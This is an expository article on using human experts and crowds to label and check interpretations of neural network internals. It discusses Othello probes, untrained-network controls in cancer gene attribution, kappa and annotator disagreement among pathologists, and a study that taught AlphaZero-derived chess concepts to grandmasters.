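| White | White | 1 | −1 | $b + w_m - w_t$ |

The two scores for black discs add up to $2b$, so $b$ has to be positive. The two scores for white discs also add up to $2b$, but they require $b$ to be negative, so no choice of weights works for both colours. A non-linear probe can learn the colour by multiplying $m$ and $t$. A linear probe for "mine" only has to read $m$.

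Suppose a labeller is given a feature that is active when square C4 holds a disc of the player about to move. The disc will be black in about half of the top positions and white in the rest. A labeller who thinks in colours might write "C4 is occupied", which wrongly implies that the feature is also active when the opponent holds the square, or might decide that the feature has no clear meaning.

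Li and colleagues' description was still useful. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between the two vocabularies, and in certain situations the researchers could use their colour probes to change the model's moves. So a description can pass a causal test and still be more complicated than the model's own encoding. Nanda and colleagues could also control the model by adding and subtracting directions in its activations.

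Expertise in Othello didn't cause this mistake. As *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out, most people picture the board in black and white, whereas the model plays both sides in turn and needs to know only which discs belong to the player about to move. Lay people, interpretability researchers and Othello champions would all probably start with the colours. But experts have many more ready-made categories than other people, and any of these, including the structures on the Gleason study's fixed list, could be a slightly wrong fit for the model.

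The human vocabulary does give researchers a place to start. Nobody would have looked for "mine" and "yours" without first having the idea of a board, and that idea has held up well. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that all of them had learned the board's layout. Knowing the field can also help correct the vocabulary, because the rules of Othello already suggest that ownership matters more than colour.

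Researchers could also use probes like those in the Othello work to choose between vocabularies. If a simple probe can recover one description of the data from the model's activations, and only a complicated probe can recover another, the first description is probably closer to what the model computes. For example, a pathologist might label a feature "large nuclei" when the network compares each nucleus with its neighbours. Researchers could train one linear probe to predict the size of a nucleus in micrometres and another to predict its size relative to the nuclei around it, and see which does better. This would take more work than in Othello because somebody has to measure the nuclei first, whereas a program can work out the state of every Othello square from the list of moves.

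### Biology that an untrained network also finds

These biases do more damage because a wrong label can make good biological sense to an expert. *Position* (2026), a paper about models of DNA, warns that an explanation may match known biology by coincidence without reflecting what the model learned. Researchers can check how often this happens by explaining a network that has learned nothing.

Grundy (2026), in *Prediction-to-Pathway Tracing*, did this with a cancer classifier. The network received the activity of 60,660 genes in a tumour sample and had to say which of 33 types of tumour it was. It was right for 93.1% of the test samples. Grundy then ranked the genes by their importance to the answer, a procedure called attribution. One of her methods, gradient times input, gives gene $i$ the score

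$$a_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i},$$

where $x_i$ is the gene's activity and $s$ is the network's score for the tumour type. The derivative measures how much $s$ would change if the gene's activity rose slightly.

The results would impress a biologist. The top genes included KLK3, the gene for the protein measured in the PSA blood test for prostate cancer, and ALB, the gene for albumin, the main protein that the liver releases into the blood. Grundy also compared the top genes with a database of gene sets from earlier experiments and found 54 statistically significant matches. Random sets of genes with similar activity averaged 14.9.

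She then repeated the analysis with untrained networks, whose weights were still random. Their top genes also matched known biology better than the random sets did, and the matches suited the tissue each tumour came from. A list that ranked genes by their average activity, without using a network, also produced matches that suited the tissue.

The formula probably explains part of this. It multiplies the derivative by the gene's activity, so very active genes tend to rank high whatever the weights are, and the most active genes in a liver tumour include those involved in liver function. Saliency, which uses the derivative alone, gave no significant matches even for the trained network.

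Grundy could tell the trained network from the controls only by testing what the classifier depended on. She replaced the values of the top ten genes for each tumour type and measured how far the classifier's margin in favour of the right answer fell. The margin is in logits, the classifier's raw scores before it turns them into probabilities.

| Ranking | Fall in the margin (logits) |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients (a related attribution method), trained network | 29.3 |
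| Gradient times input, trained network | 28.6 |
| Attribution from an untrained network | 19.9 |
| Average activity of each gene | 17.1 |
| Saliency | less than 1 |
| Random genes with similar activity | less than 1 |

The trained network's rankings did best, but the untrained network's ranking produced about 70% of their effect. It had apparently picked out genes that the trained classifier does use, but only because those genes are very active in the tissue concerned. If Grundy had compared this ranking only with random genes, it would have looked like an excellent explanation, even though it contains no information about the classifier's training. The random sets of features in the Gleason ablation may also have been too easy a comparison.

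Even the trained networks didn't agree on the genes. Grundy compared their lists using the Jaccard index, the number of genes that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. Networks trained from different random starting points averaged 0.23. Two lists of ten genes that share four would score 4/16, or 0.25. A biologist might approve both lists, although they differ on which genes the network relies on. Grundy also concludes that the matches mostly reflect the type of tissue, not the cancer. Healthy prostate tissue also makes PSA, so a doctor who takes KLK3 as a sign that the network has learned about malignancy would be reading too much into it.

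Computer scientists have used the model-randomisation test to check explanations since Adebayo and colleagues proposed it in 2018. The test replaces a network's weights with random numbers, and if an explanation hardly changes, it isn't explaining the network. Guided backpropagation and deconvolution, two popular ways of highlighting important parts of an image, failed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the test necessary but not sufficient, since an explanation can change with the weights and still be uninformative. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) reports a similar need for controls in models of individual cells, where the biological conclusions depended on the choice of baseline.

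Expert approval needs this kind of control too. Pathologists could judge panels of top tiles from a trained network and an untrained copy, without knowing which was which. An untrained network still responds to colour and contrast, so its top tiles might all be deep purple, and a pathologist could reasonably label them "densely packed nuclei". If the pathologists found a clear concept in 90% of the trained network's panels and 70% of the untrained copy's, most of their approval would be due to tissue being full of things they can name. The high approval rate in the Histoscope study would be much less impressive if an untrained copy scored nearly as high.

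A large gap between the two networks would show that training had made the features more recognisable, but we would still need to test predictions on new tiles to find out which labels are right. Experts' objections can be more informative than their approval. If a pathologist points out that the cells in the tiles aren't macrophages, the label "anthracotic macrophages" is probably wrong, whatever the network computes.

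## Disagreement among annotators and what it means for labels

Two pathologists may disagree about whether the cells in a feature's top tiles are macrophages. To interpret this, a researcher needs to know how often pathologists disagree about such cells in general. Studies of annotators, people who sort texts or images into categories, have measured disagreement on many kinds of material. Their results help researchers decide whether conflicting labels are due to a careless labeller, an unclear feature or a poor set of examples.

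### Kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. But two people who guess will also agree some of the time. Kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement, and $p_e$ is the share we would expect if each rater answered at random but kept their own rates of yes and no. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement below chance.

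In this invented example, two pathologists say whether each of 100 tiles shows macrophages:

| | B says yes | B says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A says yes | 45 | 10 | 55 |
| A says no | 5 | 40 | 45 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 85 tiles, so $p_o$ is 0.85. By chance, both would say yes on 0.55 × 0.50 = 27.5% of tiles and no on 0.45 × 0.50 = 22.5%, which makes $p_e$ 0.50. Kappa is therefore 0.35/0.50, or 0.70.

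Now suppose macrophages are rare, and both pathologists say yes on only five tiles and no on 80, with the same 15 tiles in dispute. They still agree on 85%, but $p_e$ rises to 0.78 and kappa falls to 0.32. Most features are active on only a few tiles, so high percentage agreement about them may mean very little. For example, the Histoscope tool and the pathologists matched on 64% of features, but kappa is only about 0.18 because the pathologists called nearly every feature single-concept.

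Two variants come up below. Fleiss' kappa handles more than two raters, and weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses on a scale.

### Why people disagree

Annotators can disagree because one of them made a mistake, the item is ambiguous, or they take different views of it. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, argued that researchers too often treat all disagreement as a sign of poor work. They asked crowd workers (lay people who do small paid tasks online) and medical experts which relation a sentence expresses between two terms, such as "treats" or "causes". Their scheme scores the annotators, the sentences and the relation categories separately.

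Some of the sentences were ambiguous. One describes how, when antibiotics were in short supply, people used DDT against the insects that spread typhus. Annotators disagreed about whether it expresses that antibiotics treat typhus, though they were unanimous about a sentence that calls antibiotics the first-line treatment. In other cases the categories caused the disagreement. When a sentence linked a drug to a disease in kidney patients, some annotators chose "cause" and others "side effect", and most experts couldn't tell which of the two it expressed.

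The experts also interpreted the task differently. One sentence mentions only that a physician was the first to identify the relationship between haemophilia and a type of joint damage. The experts marked the relation as "causes" because they knew that haemophilia causes the damage. The crowd workers read the sentence literally and marked no relation. Neither group was wrong about medicine, but the experts labeled what they knew about the disease rather than what the sentence stated. A pathologist who labels a feature can make the same mistake by describing what is true of the tissue instead of what the tiles have in common.

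Aroyo and Welty conclude that experts are not significantly better than the crowd, because the crowd's average accuracy was 81% and the experts' was 79%. The experts' deficit comes from one vague relation, "associated with", on which they scored 31% and the crowd scored 87%. Averaged over the other 11 relations, the experts scored 84% and the crowd scored 80%.

It took about 15 annotators for the spread of answers to a sentence to stabilize. The expert studies of model internals have used between two and five people, too few to distinguish one eccentric labeller from a minority view. The Gleason study had panels of three, but it kept the share of the panel that outlined each structure. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) reviewed annotation research from 2020 to 2025 and call the usual habit of treating disagreement as noise a "consensus trap".

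With enough labellers, researchers could separate the sources of disagreement about a feature. If they asked the same people again a few weeks later, careless mistakes would change but views would mostly persist. If nearly all the labellers disagreed with one another about one feature but agreed about the rest, the problem would lie in that feature or its examples. If the tumour pathologists gave one answer and the technicians another, the two groups would probably hold different views of the feature.

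### Pathologists on ordinary biopsies

Experts disagree a good deal even about real tissue and familiar categories. *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015) compared 6,900 diagnoses by 115 practising US pathologists with the consensus of three internationally recognised breast pathologists. Each of the 115 diagnosed 60 breast biopsies, from one slide per case. Atypia means abnormal-looking cells that are not cancer but raise the risk of it, and ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) means cancer-like cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts.

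| Consensus diagnosis | Same diagnosis | More severe | Less severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 87% | 13% | n/a |
| Atypia | 48% | 17% | 35% |
| DCIS | 84% | 3% | 13% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | n/a | 4% |

Overall, 75.3% of the diagnoses matched the consensus (kappa 0.66). Of the 27 pathologists who saw one of the atypia cases, nine called it benign, 13 atypia and five DCIS. The three panel members' own independent diagnoses were unanimous for 75% of cases, and for atypia cases, only 80% of those diagnoses matched the panel's later consensus.

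These rates don't carry over directly to a hospital, because Elmore and colleagues deliberately included many cases of atypia and DCIS, and the participants couldn't ask for a second opinion or extra stains. The consensus can't be equated with the truth either, since, as the researchers point out, there is no evidence that the panel's diagnoses predict patient outcomes better than the participants' do.

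Experience made a modest difference. Pathologists who saw at least 20 breast cases a week matched the panel 80% of the time, compared with 72% for those who saw fewer than five. Confidence was a better predictor, with 79% agreement when participants felt fairly sure and 60% when they didn't. Kahneman and Klein's warning about confidence would suggest a weaker relationship, but pathologists get feedback on their diagnoses. *Inter-observer variability between general pathologists and a specialist in breast pathology* similarly reports that agreement depended on the diagnosis. It was good for high-grade DCIS, moderate for one common form of atypia and low for some other lesions.

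Elmore and colleagues describe breast disease as a continuum that pathologists divide into categories. If a feature in a breast model responded only to atypia, some pathologists would still label it "benign" and others "DCIS". Their disagreement would come from where they draw the boundaries, so it wouldn't show that the feature has several meanings. Before researchers attribute conflicting labels to a feature, they should check how well the same annotators agree on ordinary slides of the same tissue.

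### Images of what a model looks for

One study of model internals did make this check. Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, added a simple classifier to UNI, the pathology model from the Histoscope study, and generated two kinds of image from it. To make a class visualisation, they started from a random image $x$ and changed it step by step until it got as high a score $s_c$ as possible for one class:

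$$x^* = \arg\max_x\, s_c(x)$$

To make an activation atlas, they recorded the model's activations on many real patches of tissue at layer 14 of 24 and arranged them on a map with similar ones close together. They divided the map into cells, averaged the activations in each cell to get $\bar f$, and generated an image that produces roughly the same activations:

$$x^* = \arg\min_x\, \lVert f_{14}(x) - \bar f \rVert^2$$

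Four pathologists, one of them board-certified, then classified real patches and generated images. The table gives their agreement as Fleiss' kappa. "Merged" means all adenocarcinomas (cancers that form glands) count as one category. In the set of five cancers, the adenocarcinomas are the colon and rectal cancers.

| Images | Categories | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Real patches | Nine types of bowel tissue | 0.75 |
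| Class visualisations | Nine types of bowel tissue | 0.31 |
| Atlas | Nine types of bowel tissue | 0.58 |
| Atlas | Five cancers, merged | 0.82 |
| Atlas | Five cancers, separate | 0.59 |
| Atlas | Eleven cancers, merged | 0.37 |
| Atlas | Eleven cancers, separate | 0.11 |

Kappa drops from 0.82 for coarse groups to 0.11 for subclasses. Separating the adenocarcinomas lowers it by about 0.25, whether the set has five cancers or eleven. Going from five cancers to eleven lowers it by more than 0.4, so most of the drop comes from the larger and more varied set.

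Gustav and colleagues think the model reflects real ambiguity in the tissue, because agreement on the atlases was low for the same sets of categories on which the pathologists agreed less about real images. Their explanation is convincing for some pairs of categories. Cancers of the colon and rectum form similar glands. Smooth muscle and the connective tissue around tumours, which the pathologists often confused, are both pink and full of long thin cells.

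But ambiguous tissue can't explain why kappa fell from 0.75 to 0.31 on the nine tissue types, because the categories and the pathologists were the same. The categories weren't very ambiguous for the classifier either, since it correctly classified 92% of patches for the nine tissue types and 86% for the eleven cancers. The class visualisations must therefore leave out much of what the model uses, or show it in a form that pathologists can't read. An image that gets the highest possible score for "muscle" doesn't have to look like muscle. Borowski and colleagues had already found that people learn less about a unit from synthetic images than from photographs.

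Disagreement about the atlases is harder to interpret. A middle layer may not separate cancers that the final layer does, so some of the ambiguity could be real at that stage. But the averaging could also have blurred the images. If an atlas cell contains patches of two cancers, their average may not correspond to any tissue, and pathologists would disagree about it even if they could identify every patch.

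Pathologists may disagree about a generated image because the image is poor or, as Gustav and colleagues believe, because the tissue is ambiguous. Researchers could find out which by showing them the real patches from each cell separately from the generated image. If the pathologists agreed about the patches but not the image, the image would be poor. If they disagreed about both, the tissue would be ambiguous. Until somebody does this, low agreement on generated images is weak evidence about the model. The top tiles of a sparse autoencoder feature avoid this problem because they show real tissue.

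### How many lay people equal one expert

Several lay people together may do as well as an expert. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, had ten crowd workers rate 100 news headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative they were. Across the six emotions, the average correlation with experts' ratings was 0.42 for a single worker and 0.58 for another expert. The averaged ratings of four workers did as well as one expert's. Two workers were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, but joy took seven and surprise nine, and for fear even ten fell slightly short.

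The workers also caught an expert's mistake in another task, which asked what kind of president a text was about. The expert had chosen "head of a company" for a sentence about the Egyptian president, and nine out of ten workers disagreed.

Snow and colleagues chose tasks that come naturally to lay people, and pooling works well on such tasks because the mistakes are mostly independent. If each person is right 87% of the time, a majority of three is right about 95% of the time. But pooling makes labels less accurate when annotators lack the necessary knowledge. If each person has only a 30% chance of recognising a hobnail cell, a majority of three is right 22% of the time and a majority of nine only 10%. So although four lay people may match one expert on headlines, no number of them would match a pathologist on some features.

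Hate speech is difficult to label less because annotators lack knowledge than because they hold different views. In *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?*, Waseem (2016) compared crowd workers' labels for 6,909 tweets with those of feminist and anti-racism activists, whom he treated as experts. The crowd majority labelled 5.8% of the tweets racist and 19% sexist, while the activists labelled 1.4% racist and 13% sexist. Kappa between the crowd majority and the activists was only 0.34, but it was 0.70 for tweets on which the crowd workers all agreed. Waseem suggests saving experts' time by sending them mainly the tweets the crowd workers disagree on.

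This could work for labelling too, but only if unanimous crowds are usually right. The evidence that they are comes from material that lay people understand. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, one expert agreed with the crowd majority on 88.3% of 120 items (kappa 0.73) and on 96.3% of those where the crowd was unanimous. *Why They Link* (2026) gives a kappa of 0.793 between crowd workers and experts on why people put links in their posts, but the experts saw only posts on which the crowd had largely agreed. Lay people agree on easy items, but with tissue they could also agree because an item misleads them all in the same way.

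Crowds do worse where the experts apply a theory. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared crowd and expert ratings of how empathic a message was. Weighted kappa between the two groups ranged from 0.1 to 0.63 depending on the aspect of empathy, with a median of 0.33. The crowd also gave higher ratings on average. Adding more raters wouldn't have removed this bias, because most of them shared it.

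Disagreement among experts may be more informative than disagreement among lay people. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), subject specialists classified ten texts on which language models agreed and ten on which they didn't. The specialists agreed with each other 93% of the time on the first ten and 60% on the second ten. Agreement among crowd workers was fairly low on both sets, so it gave little indication of which texts were hard. Twenty texts is a very small sample, but the result suggests that a second pathologist is useful even when the first is good, because disagreement between them may mean that the tiles are ambiguous. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), expert annotations were of higher quality than those of students, crowd workers and a language model, but they all came from one expert, so we don't know whether another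 would have given the same answers.

### Pooling crowd ratings of labels

*Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) adapts crowd ratings to test labels for model internals. Each rater sees a label and 15 images and marks the images that contain what the label describes. The researchers then calculate how well the answers correlate with the unit's activation, across both weak and strong activations. Checking every image would cost too much, so they pick the most informative ones and correct for the selection. They report that this reduces the number of images by a factor of about 13, and that a better way of combining the ratings reduces the number of ratings per image by a factor of about three. Together, these reduce the total number of ratings by a factor of about 40.

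An earlier version of the work, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), sets out how the ratings combine. If $\alpha$ of $m$ raters see the concept in an image, the probability that it is there is

$$P = \frac{\beta(1-\eta)^{\alpha}\eta^{m-\alpha}}{\beta(1-\eta)^{\alpha}\eta^{m-\alpha} + (1-\beta)\eta^{\alpha}(1-\eta)^{m-\alpha}},$$

where $\beta$ is the probability before anyone has looked and $\eta$ is the chance that a rater makes a mistake, which the researchers measured at about 13%. Two raters who both say yes raise a starting probability of 50% to 98%. If the concept is rare and the starting probability is 1%, the same two answers raise it to only 31%.

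The most efficient version takes $\beta$ from SigLIP, a model that judges how well an image matches a text, and never lets it fall below 0.001. This makes sense for everyday photographs, but when the method is used on a specialist model, SigLIP's lack of specialist knowledge could outweigh the experts' judgement. If SigLIP didn't recognise hobnail cells and gave a tile that minimum, two pathologists who both saw hobnail cells would raise the probability to only about 4%, or 27% if pathologists made mistakes just 5% of the time.

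The formula also assumes that all raters make random mistakes at the same rate on every concept. Oikarinen and colleagues estimated that rate from clear concepts such as "lizard". They acknowledge that their crowd might favour simple labels over ones that need domain knowledge, and that specialist labels may need expert raters. A version for pathology would need separate error rates for pathologists and lay people on each term, estimated from tiles whose content is already known.

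Even on networks trained on everyday images, the best labelling method reached an average correlation of only about 0.2. Recent methods that use language models did no better than simpler ones, partly because they focus on the strongest activations.

### Perfect agreement on a wrong answer

High agreement among experts doesn't make a label correct. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to measures of agreement, warns that experts with similar backgrounds may agree closely because they share a bias. Shapiro, Cohen and colleagues (2026) report an extreme example in *When expertise fails*, a small study of vitiligo, a disease in which patches of skin lose their colour. They showed 31 dermatologists four pictures of faces with vitiligo and asked which were real. Three were photographs, and ChatGPT had generated the fourth.

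Eight of the nine residents recognised the generated picture, but only eight of the 19 senior dermatologists did, and none of the three leading vitiligo specialists. The specialists' kappa of 1.0 must cover all four pictures, because kappa would be undefined for the generated picture alone, where all three gave the same answer. Their accuracy was 25%, so they must have misjudged the same three pictures, accepting the generated face as real and rejecting two real ones.

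The reported accuracies imply that the residents rejected 12 of the 27 real photographs they judged (44%), while the senior dermatologists rejected 34 of 57 (60%), so the residents weren't simply more inclined to call a picture fake. However, the residents were younger and may have seen more generated images, and the study can't separate age from experience. It also used only one generated picture, so it can't establish that expertise makes people worse at spotting fakes in general.

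The dermatologists then learned which picture was generated and explained which features showed it. All three specialists pointed out that the eyebrows and beard were still dark where the skin beneath had lost its colour, although vitiligo often turns such hair white. No resident mentioned this. The residents had reached the right answer but couldn't give the medical reason, and talked instead about texture, digital noise or a general sense that something was off. So the specialists had the relevant knowledge but apparently hadn't applied it while judging whether the picture was real.

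A panel of pathologists who all choose the same label could be in the specialists' position. Researchers could tell the panel that its label is wrong and ask what it missed. But people told that something is wrong will usually find a fault, and Shapiro and colleagues didn't check what the specialists would have said about a real photograph if told it was fake. A fair trial would tell the panel that a label had failed in half the cases where it had passed, and count how many convincing faults the pathologists found in those cases.

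## Chess concepts that grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Chess programs have outplayed the best people since the 1990s, so grandmasters can't assume that they know more about their subject than the network they are examining, whereas dermatologists and pathologists usually can. A strong chess model may therefore contain concepts that no expert has, and researchers can test whether experts can learn them.

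AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, which looked mainly for concepts people already had, still reports that many of them can be predicted from the program's internal activity. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people lacked, then tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

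### A concept as a direction

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. Given a position, the network suggests moves and estimates who is winning. The search uses the network to explore possible continuations, and rates one line of play highest and many others lower.

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge and assume that each one corresponds to a direction $v$ in the network's activity. They wanted concepts that motivate a plan, so they compared the preferred line with a worse line from the same position. If the preferred line increases some concept, the activity along that concept's direction should be at least as high at every step as in the worse line. They looked for the simplest direction that fits:

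$$\min_v \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v^\top z_t^+ \ge v^\top z_t^- \ \text{ for all } t \le T$$

Here $z_t^+$ is the network's activity at step $t$ of the preferred line, $z_t^-$ is the activity at the same step of the worse line, and $T$ is the number of steps. The norm $\lVert v \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of $v$'s entries, and keeping it small leaves most entries at zero. Because $v = 0$ satisfies every inequality, a further condition, such as a minimum gap between the two sides, has to rule it out.

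Suppose the activity consists of only three numbers. The table shows how much higher each number is in the preferred line than in the worse one.

| Step | First number | Second number | Third number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | −1 |

Only the first number is higher at every step. If the gap must be at least 1, the solution is $v = (0.5, 0, 0)$, which gives the other two numbers zero weight.

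Some plans are good because they avoid something, such as losing a piece. For these, the researchers reversed the inequality. They skipped pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, since the choice between them may be arbitrary. They also added worse lines that branch off later, which left fewer directions that fit.

Many directions will still satisfy the inequalities, because the two layers that Schut and colleagues searched have 16,384 numbers each and a pair of lines supplies only one inequality per step. A direction can therefore fit by accident or apply to only a single position. The inequalities also don't establish that AlphaZero uses the direction to choose its moves. Establishing that would require an intervention such as an ablation.

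### Teachable and new

The first filter kept a concept only if another network could learn it from examples. For each direction, the researchers collected other positions, called prototypes, in which the direction satisfied the same kind of inequalities. The student network was an earlier version of AlphaZero, saved during training, that picked the same move as the later version on fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. The researchers trained the student to imitate the later version on some prototypes and tested it on the rest. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

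Any lessons from a stronger player might help, so Schut and colleagues trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The students trained on prototypes learned the concept faster. After fifty passes through a small set of prototypes, they reached a level that had taken AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 training iterations. But they also did better than the other students on random positions. They therefore seem to have learned something about AlphaZero's play in general from the prototypes, which makes the grandmasters' results harder to interpret.

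The second filter was novelty. The researchers had already limited the search to positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 points apart in Elo (the standard rating of playing strength), chose different moves. A 75-point lead gives the stronger version an expected score of about 61%. Concepts found in such positions probably emerged late in training.

They then ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's own games through the network and extracted the main directions of activity in each set. The novelty score compares how well the two sets of directions can rebuild the concept:

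$$\min_{\beta} \Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i u_i^{h} \Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma} \Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma_i u_i^{a} \Big\rVert^2$$

The vectors $u_i^h$ come from the human games and $u_i^a$ from AlphaZero's, and $k$ is the number of directions used. The first term is the part of the concept that the human directions can't reproduce, and the second is the part that AlphaZero's directions can't reproduce. The researchers kept a concept only if the score was positive for every $k$ they tried, which removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Out of 1,000 candidates, 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

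Some independent evidence suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something the human games lack. In one of the two layers, AlphaZero's games produced activity in 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for the human games. The positions were about equally varied by the same measure (728 and 730), so variety in the input doesn't explain the difference.

However, it is safer to describe these concepts as rare in human play than as unknown to people. The novelty score measures what people have played, and a grandmaster might understand an idea but consider it too risky, or rarely reach a position where it works. The candidate directions also came from AlphaZero's play, which may have made them easier to rebuild from AlphaZero's games than from human games.

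### The experiment with four grandmasters

All four participants were ranked in the top 0.004% of rated players. According to Hewitt and colleagues, each had won a world title in open classical, open blitz or women's chess. Each player worked on a different set of three or four concepts.

The grandmasters first tried to find the best move in four puzzles per concept. Next they studied the same puzzles together with the continuations AlphaZero preferred. Finally they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first or last set. The 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues), reports time limits of two hours for the first set, one hour for study and two hours for the last set.

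| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

(The journal article prints a gain of 6% for the fourth player, but 6 of 16 is 37.5% and 7 of 15 is 46.7%.)

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Whole-number changes with this average and this pattern of rises and falls have an ordinary standard error of at least 0.32, so the gain is at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero, rather than the seven implied by the reported figure. This is some evidence of improvement, but with four players it is far from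 conclusive, and the researchers call the study a proof of concept.

It's also unclear what caused the improvement. No grandmaster took both sets of puzzles without studying AlphaZero's answers in between. The last set may have been easier by chance, since each concept had only four puzzles. The player who began with 0 of 12 gained the most, and someone with an unusually low first score tends to do better the second time anyway.

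Priming is a more interesting possibility. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's answers, a grandmaster may have learned that the solution is often a quiet, odd-looking move, and started looking for such moves without learning any particular concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but think top players are less susceptible because they routinely look for unobvious ideas. This is only partly reassuring, because strong players can still miss an unfamiliar win when they see a familiar one first. The student networks also improved on positions unrelated to the concept, which the researchers could detect because that experiment had a comparison group.

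Each grandmaster could serve as their own control by studying two concepts and taking the final test on four. If their score rose as much on the two concepts they hadn't studied, they would have learned AlphaZero's general style, or how to approach the test. If it rose only on the two they had studied, priming couldn't explain the gain. This design would suit a study that can recruit only a few grandmasters.

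Studies of weaker players can recruit larger groups. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, taught two common tactics, forks and pins, to online workers who knew the rules of chess. When a worker made a wrong move in practice, the first group saw only the best move. The second group also saw an empty explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and the third group instead saw the best move with an informative explanation, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". All three groups then took the same test. This design separates the benefit of an explanation from the benefit of seeing good moves. Measuring the benefit of the moves would require a fourth group that saw neither moves nor explanations.

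Schut and colleagues included no weaker players because they suspected that only people at the frontier of chess knowledge could learn such concepts from examples. They may be right, but the study can't confirm it. If club players improved as much on the same puzzles, both groups would probably be learning something simple about AlphaZero's style. If only grandmasters improved, that would be good evidence that expertise helps people acquire a model's concepts. But club players might also fail because the puzzles are too hard, so they would need easier examples of the same concept.

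### A bishop move and a queen sacrifice

AlphaZero's choice of move can look only slightly different from a grandmaster's. In one puzzle, White has to choose a ninth move. The grandmaster made a natural developing move, bishop to e3, where the bishop helps control the centre. AlphaZero moved the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, to g5.

In AlphaZero's line, Black pushes a pawn to h6 to chase the bishop away, and the bishop retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster had chosen. White's apparently wasted move has drawn the pawn forward, which leaves Black's king slightly exposed.

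The weakness matters a few moves later, when White captures a knight, lets Black take the queen, and then recaptures a bishop. White has given up a queen, worth nine points by the usual count, for two pieces worth six together. White then goes on developing pieces, without getting an immediate checkmate or winning the material back. According to Schut and colleagues, White is better if the pawn is on h6 and lost if it isn't.

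In a second puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero moved the queen to d2, and the grandmaster missed this too. In one of AlphaZero's continuations, White later sacrifices the pawn on b4, although White's king is nearby on b1. After seeing the answer, the grandmaster called the queen move "useful" because it stops a black knight from reaching e4 and protects the pawn on f4, but called the plan of pushing the b-pawn "not natural".

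These comments show that the grandmaster could give good reasons for the move after seeing it. Players also described AlphaZero's ideas as "clever" and "something new", and one called an idea very nice but "hard to spot". This praise is evidence that the ideas are plausible, but AlphaZero's strength is a better reason to believe the moves are good. The grandmaster went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles on this concept to solving 2 of 4.

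### Learning to act on a concept without naming it

Schut and colleagues wrote the descriptions of whole concepts themselves. They asked the grandmasters only to summarize their thinking on each puzzle, and never told them which concept it belonged to. For the bishop and queen moves, the researchers suggest that the concept involves using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to reach long-term and defensive goals, often by improving the placement of the pieces. A strong player could say this about many good moves, so the description wouldn't help much in predicting where the direction is active.

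The researchers admit that it isn't clear exactly what the two positions have in common. They also estimated which concepts tend to occur together or follow one another, and this linked the concept to two that already had names: "space", the amount of the board a player controls, and "recapture". These links give some idea of what the concept is about, but they aren't enough to determine when White should provoke a pawn move and when to move the queen.

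According to Schut and colleagues' preprint, a correct move with the wrong reasoning was scored as wrong, which makes lucky guesses less of a concern. But a player can reason correctly about one position without seeing what it shares with the next, so whether the players understood the concept depends on what counts as understanding.

A sorting task would test this more directly. Researchers could mix new prototypes of two concepts the grandmaster had studied, ask which belong together, and check the answers against the concepts' directions. A player who solves the puzzles but can't sort the prototypes has perhaps become better at finding AlphaZero's moves without learning the concept. If a player can sort them but can't explain how, the player would still know the concept, and asking experts to write labels would underestimate what they had learned.

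People can learn from a stronger program without extracting concepts from its network. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues in which human Go players improved after superhuman programs appeared, partly by breaking away from traditional strategies. A useful test would be whether grandmasters learn more from an hour with the selected prototypes than from an hour with ordinary AlphaZero games. If they don't, the directions may still describe the model but add little as teaching material.

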